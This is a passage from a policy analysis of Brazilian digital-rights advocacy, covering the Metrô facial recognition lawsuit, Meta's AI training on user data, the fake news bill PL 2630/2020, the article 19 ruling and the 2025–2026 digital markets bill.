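The second case centres on that question. Metrô had signed a R$58.6 million contract for about 5,000 cameras on Lines 1, 2 and 3, some 600 of them with facial recognition. The plaintiffs first went to court to obtain the company's documents, then sued on 3 March 2022 to stop the system.

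Intervozes' *Lawsuit calls for a ban on the use of facial recognition technologies* names six plaintiffs: the state and federal public defenders, Idec, Intervozes, Artigo 19 and the human rights lawyers' collective CADHu. An August court order, TJSP (2022), lists all of them except CADHu. Among other coalition members, InternetLab wrote an expert opinion answering the plaintiffs' questions, and IP.rec, LAPIN and Instituto Alana (2022) asked to join as friends of the court. LAPIN had already opposed facial recognition cameras in 2021, when it led a technical note urging a veto of a state bill on their use in metro and train stations. The assembly had passed the bill with little public discussion, according to LAPIN (2021).

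According to Mendonça, the plaintiffs rely on the LGPD because Metrô would process sensitive data without consent, clear information or a prior risk assessment. They also cite the Consumer Defence Code, children's rights, and the constitutional rights to privacy and equality. They want R$42.8 million in collective damages, roughly the value of the contract after tax, to pay for projects that protect the data of people who use public services.

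Metrô says it wants to find missing people and crime suspects. It would keep images for 30 days and compare them with an outside database only under an agreement with the security agencies. It bases its legal authority on a 1974 law that makes metro operators responsible for security on their lines. Mendonça finds this unconvincing because the Constitution lists the bodies responsible for public security, and Metrô is not among them. Metrô produced an impact assessment only after the suit began, and the court sealed it. The plaintiffs replied that an assessment written after the purchase could not have informed the decision to buy.

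On 22 March 2022 the judge let Metrô install the cameras but barred it from using facial recognition. The appeal court lifted that order on 10 October. According to Palhares and Villela, it found no proof of urgency or of serious harm that would be hard to repair, and called the alleged risks premature and inconclusive. It did not decide whether the system is legal, and in 2024 the case was still waiting for a court-appointed expert to examine the technology. Metrô has been free to operate the system in the meantime.

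The campaign published a statement against Smart Sampa in November 2022, and the city suspended the tender the next month, saying it wanted to remove any doubt about the programme. In May 2023 a judge stopped the relaunched tender, citing data protection and the risk of reproducing structural racism. An appeal judge allowed it to proceed within days, J1 Diário reported. As in the Metrô case, opponents won an order from a trial judge but could not keep it in place on appeal. The Metrô cameras may be so established by the time a court reaches a final decision that removing them seems unrealistic.

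### The LGPD and police data

Before Congress passed the LGPD in 2018, Coalizão Direitos na Rede campaigned for it under the slogan "Seus dados são você" ("your data are you"). The coalition says its members actively helped discuss and draft the law. That is its own account, and many companies and academics also wanted a general data law, so the coalition's share of the credit is uncertain.

The LGPD has a large gap that directly affects facial recognition. It exempts data processing for public security, national defence and criminal investigation, and leaves these to a later law. In 2020 a commission of jurists at the Chamber drafted one. The coalition supported that draft, but said that a later bill, PL 1515/2022, copied its structure while dismantling its protections.

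In February 2023 the coalition's working group on privacy and surveillance asked the new justice minister, Flávio Dino, to back a law based on the jurists' draft. It also asked the government to:

- limit what the intelligence services may do and create outside controls over them, after a justice ministry unit under the previous government had monitored 579 public employees it considered antifascist;
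- revoke a 2020 order that let police forces pool data extracted from seized phones;
- stop buying and using surveillance tools, including facial recognition, phone-cracking software and Córtex, which tracks vehicles through roadside cameras;
- end the secrecy that the law on criminal organisations allows when police buy such tools.

The proposals repeat the ambiguity in Idec's comments. The coalition wrote that no legitimate purpose justifies facial biometrics in public security, but also that the tools should be abandoned because the law does not yet limit their use. The second reason would no longer apply if Congress passed the law the coalition was asking for. A minister could reasonably have wondered whether the coalition wanted a ban or better rules. The working group may have needed both arguments to keep all its members' support.

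### Meta's use of personal data to train AI

In June 2024, a new privacy policy allowed Meta to train generative AI on public posts and photos from Brazilian users of Facebook and Instagram. Idec, acting in its own name, complained to the ANPD that users had received too little information and could not easily refuse.

On 2 July the ANPD suspended the practice and set a daily fine of R$50,000 for non-compliance. It saw signs that Meta lacked a suitable legal basis, had not explained the change properly, made it too hard for people to object, and used children's data without enough protection. The ANPD can open such cases without a complaint, so the order of events is only weak evidence that Idec caused the decision.

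The suspension lasted less than two months. The ANPD lifted it on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps and to simplify the objection form. Meta still could not use data from users under 18 until a final decision. Idec's complaint may have helped to bring about these changes, but adults still have to object if they don't want Meta to use their posts. In the ViaQuatro case, the court had required the company to get consent first.

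## Platform regulation: from PL 2630/2020 to the digital markets bill

Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on rights online, originally made platforms liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it, with a few exceptions such as intimate images published without consent. The rule protected speech because platforms didn't have to delete every post that drew a complaint, but it also let them profit from harmful posts until a judge intervened. Most of the Brazilian dispute over platforms is about how to reduce that harm without pushing companies to delete lawful speech.

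### What PL 2630/2020 would have required

Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced PL 2630/2020, the "fake news bill", on 13 May 2020. The original text, Senado Federal's *PL 2630/2020* (2020), required platforms to label certain content, keep the labels when users forwarded it, and publish information about their moderation. It also banned "inauthentic accounts" and networks that spread disinformation.

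The Senate rapporteur, Angelo Coronel, added harsher measures in June. One of his versions would have required platforms to label posts that users reported as disinformation or hate speech, even without proof. People who shared false content, even unknowingly, could have faced three to six years in prison, Brasil de Fato reported.

The Senate passed a milder text on 30 June, by 44 votes to 32. Platforms would have had to identify users after complaints, signs of a fake or undeclared automated account, or a court order. The most disputed measure was message tracing, which would have required messaging apps to record who had forwarded widely shared messages. Under one draft, described in the industry paper *Nota técnica indústria sobre o novo relatório* (2020), apps would have kept these records for three months whenever more than five users forwarded a message to groups or broadcast lists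 within 15 days. Since an app cannot know in advance which messages will reach that threshold, it would probably have had to log far more messages than the rule covered.

By 2023 the Chamber's rapporteur, Orlando Silva, had a very different text. It would have required large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms from how their algorithms distribute content. Platforms would also have had a "duty of care" to act against certain illegal content, and extra obligations in emergencies under a "security protocol".

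### How the coalition moved from opposition to support

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's first objection, in May 2020, was that the bill would make platforms judge what is true. It warned that companies facing penalties would delete too much and rely on error-prone automated systems. The coalition wanted the bill to target the behaviour of accounts instead, for example by banning undeclared automated accounts. It also wanted the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) to coordinate a code of conduct, and users to have a chance to respond before a platform acted against them.

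After the Senate vote, Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent the Chamber a full set of amendments, *PL 2630* (2020). It asked deputies to delete message tracing entirely, because the records would include journalists, researchers and people who forward a post to denounce it, and they might later have to explain to a court why they had shared it. The coalition also wanted to bar elected officials from earning advertising money on their channels, and to make platforms share liability for paid posts when they could not identify who had paid.

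By April 2023 Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted Congress to act urgently. Its *Carta Aberta* (2023) argues that the platforms were not doing enough against disinformation and attacks on democracy. It cites as evidence the elections and the failed coup of 8 January 2023, when supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in Brasília.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's support came with conditions, and a particularly important one concerned the regulator. Silva had removed a planned supervisory body from the bill to win votes, and Anatel, the telecommunications agency, emerged as an alternative. The coalition rejected Anatel in its *Nota sobre Anatel como órgão regulador* (2023), arguing that the agency had no legal power over internet applications, lacked expertise, and made it very hard for civil society to take part. It wanted a new autonomous body, backed by a council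 representing several sectors.

This was less of a reversal than it looks, because in both years the coalition wanted transparency and a right to contest moderation decisions, and opposed letting companies decide what is illegal. By 2023 the bill was closer to those demands, although the duty of care still conflicted with them.

There is little public evidence of disagreement among members. ITS Rio, a technology institute that belonged to the coalition in 2020, analysed message tracing separately in *Rastreabilidade* (2021) and also saw a conflict with the principle of collecting as little data as possible. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica PL 2630* (2020) examines where Coronel's text clashed with the LGPD and the Marco Civil. Both papers add detail to the coalition's position without contradicting it.

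### The case against the bill, and why it stalled

Free expression groups made some of the best arguments against the 2020 text. In a joint letter published by APC, an international network of internet rights groups, organisations including Access Now, Amnesty International Brasil and Article 19 asked legislators to reject the text and start a broader debate. Disinformation is hard to define, and a vague definition gives both platforms and prosecutors power over political speech.

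The 2023 text addressed part of this criticism by focusing on systems rather than single posts. But opponents could still argue that a duty of care encourages companies to delete anything doubtful, and that a government could use emergency powers against its critics. Opposition legislators called it the "censorship bill". The label was exaggerated, but the worry about who would control the regulator was reasonable, and removing the regulator from the text did not resolve it.

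The Chamber scheduled a vote for 2 May 2023. The day before, Google used its Brazilian home page to urge users to lobby against the bill, and removed the message after the government threatened it with fines of R$1 million an hour. Silva lacked a secure majority, so the vote did not take place. A week later, Telegram told its users that the bill would end free speech. The Supreme Court ordered the company to send a retraction or face a three-day suspension, and Telegram complied. Those orders probably helped the bill's opponents, since they seemed to confirm that the state wanted to police opinions.

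IAB (2023), a legal opinion supporting the bill from the Brazilian lawyers' institute, says an alliance between the technology companies and the far right blocked the vote with false claims of censorship. This explanation leaves out the bill's own weaknesses, including the unsettled question of the regulator. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, gave up on the text and announced a working group to write another. The group produced no replacement that reached a vote.

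### The hearing of 22 January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The coalition led an open letter against the changes, and almost 200 organisations signed it. Two weeks later, the federal attorney general's office (AGU) held a public hearing on content moderation.

AGU (2025) lists 34 speakers, none of them from a platform company. Jonas Valente spoke for the coalition, Igor Britto for Idec, Mariana Valente for InternetLab and Fernanda Rodrigues for IRIS. Artigo 19, Instituto Alana and O Panóptico also had speakers, so at least seven speakers came from the coalition and its members. Bia Barbosa, the coalition's contact in Brasília in 2020, spoke for Reporters Without Borders.

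The list shows who spoke but not what they argued, so it doesn't show whether Idec, InternetLab and IRIS repeated the coalition's case or complemented it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's later written submission, *Propostas e contribuições para audiência pública para debate técnico* (2025), mentions that several civil society speakers had also prioritised legislation, which suggests at least some repetition.

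The submission asked Congress to revive PL 2630/2020, or to use it as the basis for any new bill. The coalition wanted:

- notice and a right of appeal for users whose posts or accounts a platform restricts;
- regular reports on moderation, including how many decisions platforms reverse and how long they take to act after their systems detect a problem or a user reports one;
- duties to assess and reduce systemic risks;
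- emergency measures only for a limited time, and only if a body representing several sectors approves them by a special majority;
- liability for content that someone has paid to promote.

The coalition still opposed a broad duty of care, because it would make companies decide what is legal, which is a judge's job.

The coalition also supported payment for journalism, but criticised the bills before the Chamber. Deals between platforms and publishers tend to favour large media groups, so it wanted a public fund, paid for by a tax on platforms, that would also support small and non-commercial outlets.

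The submission's consumer law argument is the part closest to Idec's work. The coalition argued that platforms belong to the consumer supply chain, so the strict and joint liability in the Consumer Defence Code already applies to them. It noted that the Superior Court of Justice has treated platform users as consumers since 2014. The national consumer secretariat could therefore investigate platforms and seek changes without waiting for Congress. Idec had made a similar argument about AI in 2024, so it probably agrees, but the submission sets out the coalition's position.

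This argument is strong for defective services and fraudulent adverts, but applying it to ordinary posts conflicts with the rest of the submission. A platform strictly liable for everything its users wrote would have a strong incentive to delete too much, which is the coalition's own objection to a duty of care. The coalition could have avoided the conflict by limiting the consumer law argument to the platform's own services and paid content, but it did not make that limit clear.

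### The Supreme Court and the child protection law

The Supreme Court was already considering whether article 19 was constitutional. The coalition wanted the court to uphold it, but to interpret it as also making platforms liable for paid content and requiring transparency and a fair process for users. It also wanted the court to recommend that Congress legislate on systemic risks. Two justices had voted to strike the article down, and the coalition warned that this would lead platforms to remove lawful posts as a precaution. Part of industry shared this concern. *O futuro da internet* (2024), a manifesto published by the software association ABES, warns of preventive removals and "private censorship".

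On 26 June 2025 the court ruled, by eight votes to three, that article 19 was partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable without a court order if they ignore a private notice about most kinds of illegal content. Liability for defamation and similar offences still requires a court order. The court presumed platforms liable for illegal adverts and paid posts, and for content spread by artificial networks. It also required them to act against especially serious content, such as child sexual abuse or incitement to terrorism, but they breach this duty only through a systemic failure. The ruling excludes strict liability for user content.

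The coalition got its rule on paid content, and the court also required platforms to adopt complaint procedures and publish annual transparency reports. But the coalition lost on the main question, because a notice from a private person now has much of the effect that only a judge's order had before. The transparency reports could help show whether platforms delete more lawful posts as a result. The government has since regulated the Marco Civil anew through two decrees, 12.975 and 12.976, which the steering committee discussed (CGI.br, 2026).

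Congress moved faster on child protection. Vieira, who had introduced PL 2630/2020, also introduced a child protection bill, PL 2628/2022. In August 2025 the influencer Felca published a widely watched video about the sexual exploitation of children online, and both chambers passed the bill within weeks. President Lula signed it on 17 September as Lei 15.211, known as the "ECA Digital". Under the law, services that children are likely to use must offer parental controls and stronger privacy settings, and must link the accounts of under-16s to a guardian. Services with adult content must verify users' ages and cannot rely on self-declaration alone. The ANPD enforces the law.

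The coalition had supported the bill in its January submission, months before the video. The submission clearly shows the coalition's position but not its influence, since the public reaction to Felca explains much better how fast the bill moved. The bill was also narrower than PL 2630/2020, and it is harder to accuse a child protection bill of censorship.

*Felca, Trump e fatiamentos digitais*, an opinion article from Democracia Socialista, a current in Lula's Workers' Party, describes how the government split its agenda. The government backed the child protection bill while preparing one bill to protect users generally and another on competition. The article warns that putting child protection first could slow the other two.

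### How the digital markets bill works

The government presented its competition bill, the digital markets bill (PL 4675/2025), on 18 September 2025. It would create a digital markets unit inside Cade, the competition authority. Idec had already argued for treating competition as a rights issue at the UN's Internet Governance Forum that June, where its representative Camila Leite Contri said that economic concentration directly affects human rights, particularly free expression, according to Digital Watch's *WS #152 a Competition Rights Approach to Digital Markets* (2025). The coalition had also welcomed the finance ministry's work on the subject in January.

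The government's text, *PL n. 4675/2025* (2025), has three stages:

1. **Revenue.** Cade can consider only groups with annual gross revenue above R$50 billion worldwide or above R$5 billion in Brazil. Either is enough. A group with R$60 billion worldwide and R$1 billion in Brazil would qualify, and so would one with R$6 billion, all of it earned in Brazil.
2. **Designation.** High revenue only makes a group eligible. The new unit investigates whether it has "systemic relevance", considering its market power, data, number of users and similar features. Cade's tribunal then decides.
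3. **Obligations.** In a separate case, Cade chooses duties for that company and must justify them economically. It could stop a company from favouring its own products, for example, or make it let users install other companies' apps.

Designated companies would also need an office in Brazil. In 2020 the coalition opposed a similar requirement in PL 2630/2020, arguing that it could cut Brazilians off from foreign services. The risk is smaller in the digital markets bill, because the rule would apply only to very large groups.

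### The critics' case

Competition authorities usually act after they find a violation. The digital markets bill would let Cade impose duties in advance. *Excesso de Intervenção Digital* (Manne, Oliveira Neto and Auer, 2026) calls this premature. The objection is serious because a practice that hurts rivals can still help consumers. A good preinstalled map app, for instance, is convenient for phone users even if it hurts other map companies. Brazil could also wait to see how the European Union's similar law, the Digital Markets Act, works out.

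But Cade would choose the duties case by case, and could take security and product quality into account. An ordinary competition case can also last so long that the smaller rival is gone before it ends. The bill seems a fairly cautious form of advance regulation, though much would depend on how well Cade justified each duty.

IAB, which had supported PL 2630/2020, was more reserved about the digital markets bill. Its *Parecer na Indicação nº 90/2025* (2026) finds the bill defensible in principle but objects that the designation criteria are too open, that Cade gets very broad powers, and that designation automatically covers a company's whole group.

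The bill could also provoke trade retaliation from the United States. In July 2025 the US government opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices, including digital trade, under a law that allows it to respond with tariffs. Most of the companies likely to face designation are American, so Washington could call the bill discriminatory. The thresholds do not depend on nationality, and large Chinese or Latin American groups could meet them too, but that may not prevent retaliation.

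The most common accusation is again censorship. Technology lobbyists used PL 2630/2020 to argue against a vote in July 2026, according to *Big techs usam PL das Fake News como fantasma contra regulação* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). By November, deputies aligned with the companies were calling the new bill "censorship 2.0", according to *Organizações lançam carta defendendo projeto que regula mercados digitais* (Melo, 2026). The accusation is weak, because the bill contains no rules on content moderation (Martins, 2026, *Câmara aprova regras de concorrência para big techs*). A more careful objection would be that any government with power over a platform's business can put pressure on it in other ways. That is a good reason to keep Cade independent, but the objection applies to competition law in general.

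### The requests of 64 organisations and the Chamber's text

In November 2026, 64 organisations endorsed the bill and asked that it restore Cade's power to review purchases of startups and make an advisory council mandatory, according to Correio do Povo's *Organizações da sociedade civil defendem PL que limita o poder*. It is unconfirmed whether Idec or the coalition signed.

The first request matters because Brazil's ordinary merger rules depend on the revenue of both sides. A startup may earn too little for its sale to need approval, even if it could have become a serious rival. The government's original bill let Cade require designated companies to submit all their mergers and acquisitions for review.

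The Chamber postponed a vote on 17 November because the rapporteur, Aliel Machado, was still negotiating with the parties, as Oliveira and Feitosa (2026), in *Sem consenso, votação do PL das big techs é adiada na Câmara*, report. It passed his substitute text on 3 December. The official summary, Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, shows several differences from the government's bill:

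| | Government's bill, 2025 | Text passed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue thresholds | R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil | Same amounts, adjusted yearly for inflation |
| Other criteria | Any of several features | Control over access or over a digital ecosystem, plus every listed feature |
| Interoperability (letting rival services connect) | Free of charge | Companies may charge |
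| Advisory council | None | Included, with academics and NGOs |

The organisations therefore got a council, though the summary does not say whether the government must set it up. The result on startups is also unclear. Cade's general unit will keep reviewing mergers, as in the original bill, but that does not settle whether designated companies must report small purchases.

The change in the criteria may matter more than either request. It addresses IAB's complaint that the criteria were too open, but it also gives companies more to contest. A platform that dominated a single market could argue that it did not operate in related markets and so did not meet one of the criteria. Data Privacy Brasil had warned in July that new designation criteria could weaken the law (Coutinho, 2026, *PL dos Mercados Digitais*). Machado's July report had also cut the length of a designation from ten years to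 six and allowed a review after two (MLex, 2026, *Brazil's digital markets bill advances in Congress with modifications*).

Deputies rejected attempts to weaken the bill further. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* lists amendments that would have required a prior conviction by Cade, limited designation to the company under investigation, or given Congress the final say. Deputies also rejected a proposal from the left-wing party Psol to stop companies from charging for interoperability.

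The bill now goes to the Senate. Congress's advisory council on communication, which backed it in October, will hold a hearing on digital markets on 7 December, according to Senado Notícias' *Conselho de Comunicação Social defende regulação de mercados digitais* (2026).
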